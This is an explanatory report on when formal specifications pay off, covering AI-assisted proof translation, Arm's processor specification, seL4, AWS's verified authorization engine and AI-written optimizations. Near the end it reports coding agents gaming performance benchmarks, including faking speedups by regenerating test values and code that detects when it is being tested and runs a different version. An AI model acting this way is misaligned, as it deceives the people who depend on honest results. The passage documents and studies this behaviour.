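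After the theorem was settled, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-6-astra to make the compiler's output faster without weakening the theorem. In 24 hours of active work, with no further human input, it produced 106 variants of the Lean compiler that built completely, including their proofs. This is the best evidence so far that γ can be close to zero, although it comes from a single run on one unusually well-specified program.

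### One definition of correctness for every translation

Theorem Labs found a way to translate from Rocq to Lean without anyone having to compare the two versions by eye. The material was *Logical Foundations*, a textbook that teaches programming and proof in Rocq. Its 1,276 statements include definitions as well as theorems, and the project translated what the theorems claim, leaving out their proofs. A tool called rocq-dove handled each statement as follows:

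1. It read the Rocq source and generated a theorem that any correct translation would have to satisfy.
2. An AI agent wrote a translation in Lean.
3. A converter turned the Lean text back into Rocq, so that both versions were in one language.
4. The agent wrote a proof that the two versions were equivalent.
5. A grader confirmed that the proof was valid, that it proved exactly the generated theorem, and that it used no unapproved assumptions.

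The difficult part was defining "equivalent". Two data types are equivalent if functions can convert each into the other and back without losing anything, and two values are equivalent if the conversion takes one to the other. This isn't strict enough for logical statements, because any two true statements would be equivalent, and "True" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". The definition therefore also compares how statements are built. A statement of the form F(A, B) must be translated as F′(A′, B′), where A′ and B′ are equivalent to A and B, and F′ matches F for all equivalent arguments, not just for A and B. A requirement like this should exclude the sort of mistake that emptied 1,091 statements in the CompCert port.

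The models translated and verified 1,237 of the statements, or 97 percent, without human help. Of the 39 left, six were very hard and blocked the other 33. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Giving the models the parts they had already verified helped. They never succeeded when they had to handle a statement together with more than nine others that it depended on.

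Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand, including 2.5 for the proofs. Comparing those 2.5 years with the 15 hours (about two person-days) gives the advertised speedup of more than 350 times. This comparison is generous because the 15 hours cover only the six hard statements and exclude the work of building rocq-dove and the software that ran the agents.

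The 2.5-year estimate is also less reliable than it looks. According to the report, it applies a historical rate of 2,558 verified lines per person-year to 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 person-years. The estimate fits the roughly 6,000 lines of Rocq source much better, and these are a more sensible basis because the rate counts lines of program, not lines of proof. Nobody has done the translation by hand, and textbook material is tidier than most software. The fourfold saving in *Proofs Promptly* is probably a better guide to projects where people also have to decide what the program should do.

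Still, the idea takes reuse about as far as it can go. An ordinary specification describes one program and applies to its later versions. With rocq-dove, people define correctness once for a whole class of tasks, and the tool derives a separate specification for each program they give it. Theorem Labs says the human effort stays constant however many codebases there are. This also gets around the size floor, because nobody has to write or read the generated specifications, even though each contains all the detail of the source program.

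The approach works only if the original program already does what people want. For a sorting function, the generated theorem would be that the new function returns the same list as the old one for every input, with no requirement that the list be in order. That suits a port or an optimization, but if the old function loses numbers, a correct translation has to lose the same ones. A new feature, such as listing people of the same age by name, changes the output and makes the theorem false. Theorem Labs argues that many features in complex codebases are variations on existing ones, so their specifications follow easily from the old ones. This may be true, but lf-lean didn't test it, because every task was a translation.

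### Human review against a specification

Many teams have neither proofs nor the expertise to write them, so they would have a person compare the code with the specification. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* reports a small experiment on this. Five experienced reviewers each examined two AI-generated banking services. For one service, they had the approved specification and design, with 20 numbered rules (for example, a failed transfer must leave both accounts unchanged). For the other, they had only a list of the service's operations. They couldn't run the code or use an AI assistant. The services contained 11 and 10 real departures from the rules.

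The reviewers found about the same share of these with the specification (52.5 percent) as without it (51.8 percent), but using it lengthened the review from 27 minutes to 48. The experimenter then repeated the comparison with AI models, which found 37.6 percent with the specification and 37.7 percent without it across 90 reviews.

The specification helped reviewers explain their findings. With it, they tied 81 percent of the problems to a particular rule, compared with none without it, because they then had no rules to cite. Citing rules matters to a bank that has to justify its decisions to a regulator, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking.

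Five reviewers are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Banking may also understate how much a specification helps, because any experienced programmer already knows that a transfer shouldn't create money. Without a specification, people might miss obscure rules, as the AI reviewers in Zietsman's experiments did. But the reviewers in the banking study overlooked nearly half of the problems even when they had the rules, so careful reading is a slow and weak way to check conformance.

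### How small γ is

The banking study gives a rough figure for human review. If reading the code alone takes 27 minutes and reading it against the specification takes 48, γ is about 1.8. Rereading a new version in full takes at most 1 on the same scale, so a specification that people check by hand never saves reading time overall.

γ is close to zero for automated tests if the owner is willing to rely on them. But in the banking study, a test suite missed real defects that the reviewers found, and the experimenter had to inspect the source to establish the correct list of defects. γ is far higher for manual testing, as with Hickey's drawing program.

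Proofs can require much less human work than reading the code. The lf-lean translation came to about 25,000 lines. If a reviewer could audit 200 lines an hour, which is only a guess, reading them would take 125 hours, and the 15 hours of human work would put γ at 0.12. With the earlier values for a port, the specification would still break even at the second implementation. For optimizations, 0.12 would be too high, since the figure for rereading the changes is only 0.10. But optimizations are easier to check than a translation into another language, and the 106 compiler variants suggest that γ can be far lower for them.

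The human time behind this average was very unevenly distributed. In lf-lean, all 15 hours went into six of the 1,276 statements, at about two and a half hours each, and solving them required an expert in proofs. The premise that checking takes little human work therefore looks sound for ports and optimizations of programs that already have a formal specification, if the owner can call on such an expert when an agent gets stuck. The premise is weaker for a new kind of program, where people may have to find the proof strategy themselves, as Sergey did for parts of Move.

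## One specification for many platforms and products

Easy conformance checks don't help much if an owner has only one program to check. In the earlier arithmetic, a specification handled change best under parallel reuse, where several implementations are in service at once and every revision serves all of them. Processor designers, cryptographers and operating-system developers worked this way long before AI systems could write code, because their users have different hardware. People made the AI-written examples partly to test whether the method works.

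### Arm's processors

A processor's instruction set architecture defines the instructions that programs can use and what each one does to memory and to the registers, the small stores that hold the values in current use. Arm designs processors and also licenses its architecture to other companies that design their own. Reid (2019), in *Defining interfaces between hardware and software*, counts more than 15 of these companies. The designs vary widely. A simple microcontroller handles instructions in order, in three stages, while a phone's processor may run them out of order and start on some before it has determined whether the program will reach them. A program should still produce the same results on both.

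In *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture*, Reid describes a five-year project to turn Arm's reference manuals into a specification that a computer can run. The manuals had over 6,000 pages and over 50,000 lines of pseudocode, an informal notation that resembles a programming language. Reid and Arm's architects worked out consistent rules for the notation. Making the pseudocode follow those rules changed about 12 percent of its lines, and running it required another 8,190 lines of supporting definitions.

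A single instruction can be simple to specify. The 16-bit ADD instruction starts with the bits 0001100, followed by the numbers of three registers, and the processor must add the contents of two of them and store the sum in the third. The hardware is more complicated because it is designed to be fast. It may begin a second addition before it has stored the result of the first, and then it has to pass that result directly to the second addition.

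Reid, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal*, explain how Arm checks a design against the specification:

1. A tool translates the pseudocode into Verilog, a language for describing hardware.
2. Engineers write an abstraction function for the particular processor. It works out, from the processor's internal signals, which register values a programmer would see just before and just after an instruction.
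3. A model checker, a program that searches systematically through possible sequences of instructions, looks for one after which the processor and the specification disagree.

Only the second step needs new code for each processor. For the five processors that Arm checked this way, that code ranged from 1,000 to 4,600 lines. Most needed about 2,500, which is 6 percent of the length of the pseudocode for Arm's application processors. The shortest didn't yet cover the floating-point registers, and the longest was for a more complex design. Line counts understate the effort, because the engineers needed a lot of help from each processor's designers to get the function right. They also ran the model checker every week and sorted through the failures.

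The model checker found bugs that ordinary testing tends to miss. In one unreleased processor, an instruction could take its input from the wrong place if it followed a conditional instruction whose condition was false. Triggering this bug took a sequence of at least five instructions. In an early trial, using about a dozen properties that engineers had written by hand, the model checker found such a sequence in two minutes. Conventional tests for this kind of bug depend on the shortcuts in a particular design, so engineers have to write new tests for every processor.

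A search up to a fixed length is weaker than a proof, because a longer sequence might still fail. Arm also left the floating-point units and the memory system to other methods. *COSMIC Formal Verification* (Ploix, 2026) describes extending the technique to CVA6-CHERI, an open-source processor with hardware memory protection. There the checks converge fully, so they cover sequences of any length. CVA6-CHERI uses the RISC-V architecture rather than Arm's, so the project reuses Arm's method but not its specification.

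Reid and colleagues mention eight processors, but three were small trials with handwritten properties. The other five, the Cortex-A32, A35, A55, R52 and M33, used the shared specification, though not all of them used the same text. The M33 is a microcontroller, and Arm's microcontrollers handle interrupts and memory protection so differently that they have a separate system-level specification. Some bit patterns are valid instructions on an application processor but unpredictable on a microcontroller. By Reid's line counts, roughly 40,000 lines of pseudocode covered four of the five processors and 10,000 lines covered the fifth. By 2019, Arm was extending the method to its next generation of processors and to its design centers in France and the United States.

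Reid and colleagues give the length of the verification code but not of the processor designs, so we can't tell from their figures whether the specification was shorter than the designs it specifies. The specification is long enough that it has to be reused to justify the work of writing it, since no company would formalize thousands of pages of manuals to check one chip.

### Other users of Arm's specification

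People who write compilers, operating systems, simulators and test suites need to know exactly what each Arm instruction does, and so do security analysts. Many of them used to copy parts of Arm's manuals into their own notations by hand. In *Machine readable specifications at scale*, Reid argues that the benefits of a machine-readable specification come from having many different users, and that each new group of users improves its quality.

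This changes when a specification becomes worthwhile, because the code audits it saves no longer have to offset all of σ. Arm would have written the manuals anyway, so only the extra work of making the pseudocode exact and keeping it exact counts. Reid considers support for many groups essential to the business case for that work.

Reuse improves the specification because different uses expose different mistakes. Arm's conformance suite for 64-bit software contains over 11,000 test programs, which execute more than 2.5 billion instructions. When Reid ran Arm's conformance tests on the specification, one test failed because an English passage contradicted the pseudocode. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, but somebody had changed it to match Arm's simulator, which followed the English. The architects confirmed that the pseudocode was right, and Arm corrected the passage, the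 test and the simulator.

The specification also helped to find gaps in the tests. A member of the team that writes the tests asked Reid to measure which parts of the architecture they exercised. One floating-point test, for example, produced results of +0 but never −0. The team later promoted the specification within Arm. An earlier attempt to replace the manuals with something more formal had failed, and Reid thinks this was probably because it needed several groups to agree at once.

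Sharing one text also involves compromises. Every group would prefer a specification in its own language. Reid recommends a simple notation, because people have to translate it into so many others, and expects a group to automate perhaps 97 to 99 percent of a task instead of all of it. For example, a readable description of floating-point arithmetic may be too slow for a simulator, so someone has to write a faster version and check that the two agree. The specification must also deliberately leave some behavior open so that it fits processors from ten years ago, rival companies' designs and processors that nobody has designed yet, since the architecture is updated every year (Arm, 2025). Reid also concedes that a single shared text puts "all your eggs in one basket".

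Reid, who led this work, doesn't estimate how much money or time it saved. But Arm decided to extend the method to more processors, which suggests that the company found it worthwhile. The case also shows that many people can benefit from a large specification even when only a handful of formal conformance checks use it.

### Cryptographic arithmetic

In cryptography, the specification can be far shorter than the code. Curve25519, a widely used method for agreeing on secret keys, uses arithmetic modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The specification of multiplication is one line:

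mul(a, b) = (a × b) mod p

A 64-bit processor can't hold a 255-bit number in one register, so fast programs often split it into five pieces of 51 bits. A program for a 32-bit processor may use ten pieces of 25 or 26 bits. When the program multiplies two such numbers, part of the product extends beyond 255 bits. Because 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by p, the program can multiply that part by 19 and add it to the lower 255 bits. It can also postpone carrying from one piece to the next. None of this is in the specification, and the best arrangement differs from chip to chip.

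Several projects prove such code correct, but they differ in how much work each new version takes. Fiat Cryptography, which Chlipala helped develop, generates code for a given prime number and processor word size. Its developers proved the generation process correct once, so another prime or word size doesn't need a new handwritten proof. Google's BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in the Chrome browser, includes code from Fiat Cryptography.

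HACL\*, a library written in the proof language F\*, reuses the implementation as well as the specification. Some processors can apply one instruction to a row of numbers, but the length of the row varies by processor. For each of several algorithms, the developers wrote a single version that works for different lengths and proved it correct. They generate the code for each kind of processor from that version.

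Amazon's s2n-bignum requires the most work per version. Its developers write assembly code by hand for Intel-compatible and Arm processors, and they sometimes write two versions of a function for different chips in the same family. Each version needs its own machine-checked proof, although the central mathematical statement is the same in each theorem.

These projects are strong evidence that people need many implementations of one specification. But they don't test the harder claim, that reuse can justify a specification that is as long as the code. A main requirement of one line takes so little work to write and audit that it would be worth having even for a single program.

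### Porting the seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps applications from interfering with one another. microkerneldude's *seL4 is verified on RISC-V* (2020), a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, a leader of the seL4 project, describes seL4 as the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C in the original version for 32-bit Arm processors, of which 7,500 were verified. The abstract specification had about 4,900 lines, a little over half as many as the C code.

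The proof was much longer than either, at 200,000 lines. Designing, documenting, implementing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. The proof uses an intermediate design specification, which adds data structures and algorithms to the abstract specification. One part of the proof shows that the design conforms to the abstract specification, and another shows that the C code conforms to the design. Both rely on a large set of invariants.

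The seL4 project next extended the proof to 32-bit Arm with virtual machine support and to Intel-compatible 64-bit processors, and then to RISC-V and 64-bit Arm. These versions share a lot of C code but manage memory differently. Each architecture has its own format for page tables, which translate the addresses programs use into locations in physical memory. The specification describes operations on those tables, so porting seL4 requires changing part of the specification as well as the code and the proof.

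According to seL4's *Architecture Split*, the developers realized when porting that copying everything and repairing the copy was a poor approach, because much of the material was similar for every architecture. They began to separate the general parts from the architecture-specific ones. For example, a general proof might depend on a certain memory-clearing step doing nothing in the model. The developers now state this as an assumption, finish the general proof once, and then prove only that the assumption holds for each architecture.

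This separation was far from complete when the later ports began. In 2022, a developer started the design specification for 64-bit Arm by copying the RISC-V files and making just enough substitutions for them to compile (seL4 change log, 2022). McInerney reported in *seL4 verification* (2024) that the separation was finished for the abstract invariants but still under way for the proofs connecting the specifications to the code.

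The ports still took a lot of work. Gernot Heiser (2020) wrote on the project's mailing list that 64-bit Arm should be no harder than the original 32-bit proof, since the team had learned so much, but that it was "essentially a new port, similar to RISC-V". In a later comment under microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), he estimated that the proof of functional correctness still needed a few person-years of highly specialist work. Three person-years would be about an eighth of the original effort, though the original 25 person-years also included design, coding and research.

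At the earlier guess of 200 lines an hour, one person could read 8,700 lines of C in about 44 hours, so the proof, at three person-years, would take more than a hundred times as long as a code audit. By that measure, the specification could never save enough work to make up for the proof. People funded these proofs because they wanted assurance that no audit could provide. With further work, the seL4 developers also proved that the 64-bit Arm version prevents an application from learning information without authorization.

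A later stage, checking that the compiler had translated the C code correctly, was much easier to reuse. The team used automatic tools that compare the C code with the finished machine code, one short section at a time. They had built the tools for 32-bit Arm, and the larger numbers on 64-bit RISC-V made the comparison much harder. After the team solved that problem, Heiser expected that doing the same for 64-bit Arm "wouldn't be too bad".

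The cost of proof affected how many verified versions people made. The 64-bit Arm proof had to wait for funding despite strong demand, and Heiser didn't expect a version for IBM's Power architecture because there was no demand. McInerney counted proofs for 18 of the kernel's 32 platform configurations. A specification that suits many platforms may therefore have few verified implementations if each takes person-years. AI could change this considerably. The seL4 team did most of its work by hand, whereas agents moved CompCert and its proof to Lean in about six weeks. However, that project moved a proof between languages rather than adapting a kernel to new hardware.

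### A drawing program in five versions

Hickey's drawing program tests the same idea on software that nobody has formally verified. Its five versions share 22,866 lines of YAML (a text format for structured data) that describe the program's panels, dialogs, tools, menus and keyboard shortcuts. The table compares the length of this shared YAML with that of each version's own code, and shows how much code each version needed specifically for the Color Panel.

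| Version | Lines of code | Length of the shared YAML relative to that code | Extra code for the Color Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 95,371 | 24% | 1,309 |
| Swift | 71,883 | 32% | 59 |
| OCaml | 69,043 | 33% | 0 |
| Python | 59,069 | 39% | 123 |
| Browser | 5,239 | 436% | about 0 |

The YAML is much shorter than the code of any of the four desktop-style versions, but it is over four times as long as the code of the browser version, which lacks some features and takes nearly all its behavior from the YAML. These ratios don't show how short a full specification would be, because the YAML leaves out details such as custom drawing surfaces and gesture handling, and much of the code has no counterpart in it.

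The Color Panel shows the saving more clearly. Hickey described it once, in 890 lines, and the five versions together needed about 1,500 more. Most of those extra lines were in Rust, where the framework didn't suit the way the YAML describes the gradient and color controls.

The versions also revealed gaps in the shared description. When a user chooses a color by hue, saturation and brightness, a saturation of zero gives gray whatever the hue. The Python and Rust versions then set the hue to zero, which stands for red, so a user who started with green, dragged the saturation to zero and raised it again would get red. The Swift and OCaml versions kept the old hue. The YAML had allowed both behaviors, so Hickey added a requirement to preserve the hue.

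Three of the four native versions made a similar mistake with printing colors, discarding the cyan, magenta and yellow settings when black reached 100 percent. Two versions filled the list of recent colors with every shade that a slider passed through, because the YAML didn't specify that a color counts as recent only once the user has settled on it. The versions also differed in when they rounded a color to one of the "web safe" values. In the fifth case, only the Python version discarded a color code that the user had typed, and Hickey clarified when a dialog has to read the new value.

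Hickey reports that the second version revealed most gaps and the third revealed some subtler ones. Later versions mainly confirmed that earlier corrections had reached every port. Three or four versions would probably have brought most of this benefit, so it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of implementations.

The work of checking does grow in proportion to the number of versions. The Color Panel has 98 numbered scenarios for a person to try, which makes 490 trials across five versions, and a sixth version would add 98 more. It is only one of 14 panels. The project also has about 4,600 automated test functions, but these don't reliably catch problems with appearance or timing. In the earlier formula for parallel reuse, the shared YAML keeps uσ small, but a large γ still counts once for every version.

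### Specification or shared code?

Hickey's YAML may not be a specification at all. Each version of the drawing program contains an interpreter that reads the YAML files at startup and builds the working interface from them. Without those files, the program would lose its panels and menus, whereas a sorting function would still run if someone deleted its written specification. In this respect the YAML is source code in a specialized language. The OCaml version's Color Panel, for example, comes directly from it.

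Checking conformance then means checking that each interpreter, together with the code around it, handles the YAML correctly. A programmer can't forget a button that the interpreter creates automatically, so nobody has to compare a separately written button with the YAML.

But the YAML also resembles a specification. By Wayne's test, a specification should allow more than one program, and the five versions behaved differently even though they read the same files. Hickey could compare their behavior with a written requirement, such as keeping the old hue. The YAML is best understood as shared code for the parts that the interpreters build, and as a partial specification for the code that people or AI systems write separately.

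Most of the saving on the Color Panel comes from not writing the same interface five times, which is the kind of saving that older models of reusable code describe. The Color Panel is weaker evidence that one specification can save people from auditing five independent programs.

*The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026) describes GeneXus, an older commercial system in which developers maintained a model of their data and business rules, and a fixed generator turned it into Cobol, Java, C# or RPG. They didn't read the output, much as most programmers don't read the machine code from a compiler. They could rely on the generator because it always translated a model the same way. An AI system may write a different program each time, so somebody has to check every result.

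### Twenty programs from two specifications

Di Santi's own experiment avoids the problem of shared code because the AI model never saw an earlier program. The model, GPT-5.6 Luna, received a fixed specification and wrote a complete program in LLVM IR, a low-level language that compilers use internally. It did this ten times for each of two specifications. All ten programs written from a specification were given the same tests.

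The first specification, about 75 lines long, describes how to price an order. It has tables of discounts and sales taxes, and it requires "banker's rounding", which rounds an exact half to the nearest even number. On a $2.00 order in California, the tax of 7.25 percent comes to 14.5 cents, so the program has to charge 14 cents, while ordinary rounding would give 15. The program must also reject an unknown tax jurisdiction instead of assuming a rate of zero.

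The second, about 185 lines long, determines whether a user may perform an action on a document or a system. It deliberately includes two conflicting rules. One allows a user named Dave to approve changes to the system settings during working hours from the company network, and the other always forbids it. Prohibitions take priority, so his request must always be denied.

All 20 programs passed. Each pricing program was tested on 1,013 cases and each authorization program on 1,020, most of them random. The authorization specification calls for at least 14 specific examples, but the results list only 12. The other two may have been counted elsewhere, since Di Santi says the suite covered the situations they describe.

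Di Santi doesn't report how long the programs were, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the specifications were shorter. They probably were, because LLVM IR spells out operations that a higher-level language would express in a few words, and each program also had to read and check its input. About half of the authorization specification consists of examples, test requirements and operating conditions, which a program doesn't need to contain.

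Ten successes leave the method's failure rate quite uncertain. If each newly generated program independently has a probability p of failing the tests, the chance that all ten pass is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.26, so the results for each specification are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 26 percent. Combining all 20 results would lower the limit to about 14 percent, but this assumes that the two tasks are equally difficult. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, Di Santi would need 299 passes without a failure.

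This calculation covers only failures that the tests can detect. The same model wrote all 20 programs, so they may share its habits and its misreadings of the specification. A different model might fail more often, or on different cases. Still, the experiment shows that a clear specification can be enough for a model to repeatedly produce small working programs that store no data between runs, without copying an earlier implementation.

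These examples are weaker evidence that people want so many implementations. All ten authorization programs, for example, were for the same kind of Apple computer, and a company would need only one. Hickey chose five platforms partly to test the method. The needs of Arm's customers and of people who run cryptographic software on different chips are better evidence of demand, because a program for one machine often can't run, or runs slowly, on another.

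## Rewriting and speeding up a program under a fixed specification

An owner with different kinds of hardware has a reason to run several implementations at once. An owner who needs only one at a time will want a second only to replace the first, perhaps because the first is too slow or its language allows too many memory errors. In that case, the value of reusing the specification depends on how often replacements happen and how much work each one takes.

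### Amazon's authorization engine

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, write policies about who may do what with their data. A policy might let a user called eve read and write the files in one folder whose names match photo-\*.jpg, where the star stands for any characters. A program called the authorization engine allows a request if at least one policy allows it and none denies it. More than 200 AWS services together call this engine over a billion times a second.

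*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how AWS spent four years replacing its authorization engine with a formally verified one, which went into service in early 2024. The old engine was a Java program, about ten years old when the project began. Its engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a complex change, even an optimization, wouldn't disrupt some customer. With an exact specification, they could prove that a faster engine made the same decisions.

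Verification tools for Java couldn't handle the old engine's use of exceptions and mutable data, so the team wrote the new engine in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and translated it into Java.

They also needed something to prove it against. AWS had a guide to the policy language that ran to 111 pages, according to McLaughlin (2022), in *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, but ordinary documentation isn't exact enough for a proof. The team recovered a specification from the old engine in four steps:

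1. Engineers read the Java code and its documentation and wrote an executable model of the engine in Scala, a language that works well with Java. This took about two months and 1,100 lines.
2. They ran the old engine's tests on the model, then compared the two on generated policies and requests. The engine would have denied almost any random request immediately, so they wrote generators that made requests likely to match the policies. This work took about three person-months and revealed 13 differences, which they corrected in the model.
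3. They moved the model into Dafny and repeated the tests.
4. They proved 52 general statements about it, for example that a single denial overrides any number of permissions.

The last step was partly a substitute for an audit. A false statement would have meant that the specification was wrong or that the old engine did something nobody expected.

For essentially every function in the specification, the engineers then wrote a faster procedure and proved that it returns the same value on all inputs. They also built their own compiler from Dafny to Java, because the existing one produced slow, hard-to-read code, and the people who operated the old engine wanted to review the new one. The team tested the compiler on randomly generated programs and ran a separate checking tool on its output, but nobody proved the compiler correct.

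### Matching a wildcard pattern

One of these functions decides whether a text matches a pattern such as photo-\*.jpg. A question mark in a pattern stands for any one character, and a star stands for any number of characters, including none. The specification compares the two from left to right:

- If both are empty, they match.
- If only the pattern is empty, they don't match.
- If only the text is empty, they match if the pattern starts with a star and the rest of the pattern also matches the empty text.
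- If the pattern starts with a star, they match if the rest of the pattern matches the whole text (the star covers nothing), or if the whole pattern matches the text without its first character (the star covers that character and perhaps more).
- Otherwise, the first characters must agree and the remaining pattern must match the remaining text.

A careful reader can check these rules in a few minutes, but a computer may need a very long time to follow them. Each star can lead to two further comparisons, each of which can lead to two more. For example, the function calls itself so often that it runs 537,471 times to determine that a pattern of ten stars followed by the letter b doesn't match a text of ten a's. With twenty stars and twenty a's, it runs about 407 billion times. Nearly all of these calls are repeats, since there are only 462 different combinations of remaining pattern and remaining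 text.

Removing duplicate stars would solve this case, and the AWS team proved that doing so never changes the answer. But longer patterns of the form \*a\*a\*a\*b cause the same problem.

The new engine uses a loop instead, and its running time grows at most with the square of the input's length. Chakarov and colleagues print only the beginning of the loop, but the usual loop-based method stores only the position of the most recent star. When a later character fails to match, the program returns to that star, extends it by one character, and tries again. Given the pattern "photo-\*.jpg" and the text "photo-a.jpg.jpg", it first lets the star cover only "a". This leaves the second ".jpg" unmatched, so it keeps extending the star until it covers "a.jpg". It never has to return to an earlier star, because the latest one can cover any extra characters.

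The team proved that for every pattern p and every text t,

wildcardMatch(p, t) = WildcardMatch(p, t),

where the name with the small w is the loop and the other is the recursive definition. A proof of this kind needs a condition that stays true on every pass through the loop. For the usual method, it is roughly that the whole pattern matches the whole text exactly when the latest star and everything after it match the text from the point the program has reached with that star.

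The complete loop takes 220 lines of Dafny, including 111 that only help the verifier and don't appear in the running program. The recursive definition takes 11 lines. If someone later finds a faster loop, those lines will still be the specification, and nobody will have to audit them again.

### What the new engine cost and gained

The finished project has 11,570 lines of specification and proof for 2,751 lines of implementation, plus 1,557 lines describing how Java's standard library behaves. Chakarov and colleagues don't count the specification and the proofs separately. The best clue to the specification's length is the early Scala model. It had 1,100 lines, but it relied on a library for wildcard matching, which the Dafny specification defines itself. If the final specification is about as long as the model, it is about 40 percent as long as the implementation, and most of the 11,570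 lines are proof.

The size floor was therefore probably not the main difficulty. A third of the project's effort went to the specification, implementation and proofs, a third to the compiler, and a third to testing. Much of the work on the compiler and the tests was a one-time effort, like σ in the earlier formula. Chakarov and colleagues don't give the number of person-years, so we can't calculate a break-even point.

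The proofs needed repeated repair. Dafny passes each proof to an automatic solver, and a seemingly unrelated code change or a new version of a tool may cause the solver to fail on a proof it could find before. Most changes eventually broke at least one proof, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team standardized the machines that ran the verifier, added warnings about unstable proofs, and rewrote the worst proofs to rely less on automation. The number of checks flagged as unstable fell from 41 to 4, but the proofs in the text-handling module grew from 300 lines to 1,100.

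In the earlier example, optimizations could justify writing the specification only if γ was below 0.1. For a program of 2,751 lines, two weeks of repairing proofs could easily push γ above that. AI systems may now be able to do much of this repair work. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes a tool with which even Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, produced correct proofs for 86 percent of a standard set of Dafny programs.

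During 2023, AWS ran the new engine beside the old one on real requests, while the old engine still made the decisions. The team went through eight versions, and the last agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. All seven mismatches they found along the way came from errors or gaps in the specification.

These trials also showed where the new engine was slow. Engineers removed repeated computations, avoided copying data that the program wouldn't change, and wrote specialized versions of some library functions. They proved each optimized version correct before including it in the next trial, and never found a difference in behavior caused by an optimization. The team reran the proofs after every change, according to AWS's *An unexpected discovery*.

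Average latency, the time the engine takes to answer a request, fell by 65 percent. On four heavily used services, latency for the slowest 1 percent of requests fell by 83 percent. Some of the speedup didn't depend on the proofs, since the new engine was faster even before these optimizations. AWS could also have optimized the old engine without proofs, but its engineers were reluctant to take that risk.

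The case shows that several successive implementations can share most of a specification. The exact number is unknown because the eight trial versions included corrections to the specification as well as optimizations, and Chakarov and colleagues don't report how many were optimizations. AWS may not have needed many, because at a billion requests a second, a large reduction in computing time could justify the specification even if it governed only a few versions. The earlier formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only the effort of reading and checking.

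### Optimizations by AI systems

AWS's engineers wrote the optimizations and proofs themselves. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to do both. Each agent was given a working Lean function and had to write a faster one and prove that the two give the same result on every input. Lean's kernel checked the proof in a fresh copy of the project, so the agent couldn't change the original function to make the theorem easier.

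Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 156 of the 189 functions in the Verina benchmark. One function finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, meaning the largest number of elements that can be picked in order so that each is bigger than the one before. The original tries both taking and skipping each element, so it takes exponential time, like the wildcard definition. The agent's version stores partial results in a table and ran more than 4,000 times faster on the test inputs.

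Most gains were much smaller. Only 38 of the 189 functions became more than twice as fast, and the median speedup was about 12 percent. Verina's original functions also leave more room for improvement than production code usually does, because they were written to be correct rather than fast.

For a more realistic test, Ye and colleagues had agents translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. In 17 of the translated programs, agents sped up 92 functions and proved the faster versions equivalent to the ones they replaced. These changes made the programs about 12 percent faster on average and improved 47 of 51 typical uses. But the optimized programs were still nearly seven times slower than the programs they were translated from. The agents also couldn't optimize functions that read files or use the network, because Lean doesn't define what those operations do.

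Coding agents can also speed up ordinary software, where tests are usually the only check. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined ten public sets of AI-written optimizations. On 384 of 450 tasks, at least one set had a version that matched or beat the human expert's, and on 449, at least one had a version faster than the original code. These figures use the best of ten attempts at each task, so a single agent would do worse.

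An agent can pass the tests without doing the task. Ye and colleagues cite an apparent sixfold speedup that came from regenerating the test values instead of storing them, and an audit that found errors in 39.5 percent of the graphics-processor programs that one optimization system had accepted. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) attributes some of the largest speedups on its tasks to shortcuts that work only on the benchmark. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes a more elaborate trick, in which the program inspects its own call stack (the record of which functions are currently running) to detect whether it is being timed or tested, then runs a different version in each case.

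A proof of equality would rule out the wrong answers in these examples, but it wouldn't show that a program is fast outside the benchmark. Ye and colleagues dealt with that separately by hiding the timing inputs from the agents.

### Translations by AI systems

Many organizations want to move old C programs to Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Dozens of research systems now use AI to do this, and each checks in some way that the Rust behaves like the C. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) tested these checks for the 11 systems that had released suitable material by running the C and Rust versions of programs on new inputs.

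All 11 systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, including 93 that caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of those, the released check had never compared the original and translated programs on an input that would reveal the defect.

A system called VERT translated a C function into Rust incorrectly. The C computes n(2n − 1), but the Rust computes n², so for n = 3 the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. According to VERT's records, the translation passed both random testing and model checking. In the released version, however, the model checker never reached the line that compares the two results. Another system, His2Trans, translated a function that appends a given number of characters to a text. The Rust version ignored the number, so a request to append one character of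 "hello" added the whole word. The system ran 14 tests on the function's library, but none of them called the function.

The true number of defects is probably higher. When Hassnain planted bugs in translations to measure how well the new tests worked, the tests caught between 20 and 91 percent of them, depending on the system. Testing can still be useful, since the checks worked well when they compared complete outputs on inputs that could expose the bugs. But of the 34 systems Hassnain surveyed, only *Heimdall* (2026) had its check tested on translations known to be wrong. It accepts a translation only if a formal comparison finds the two programs equivalent.

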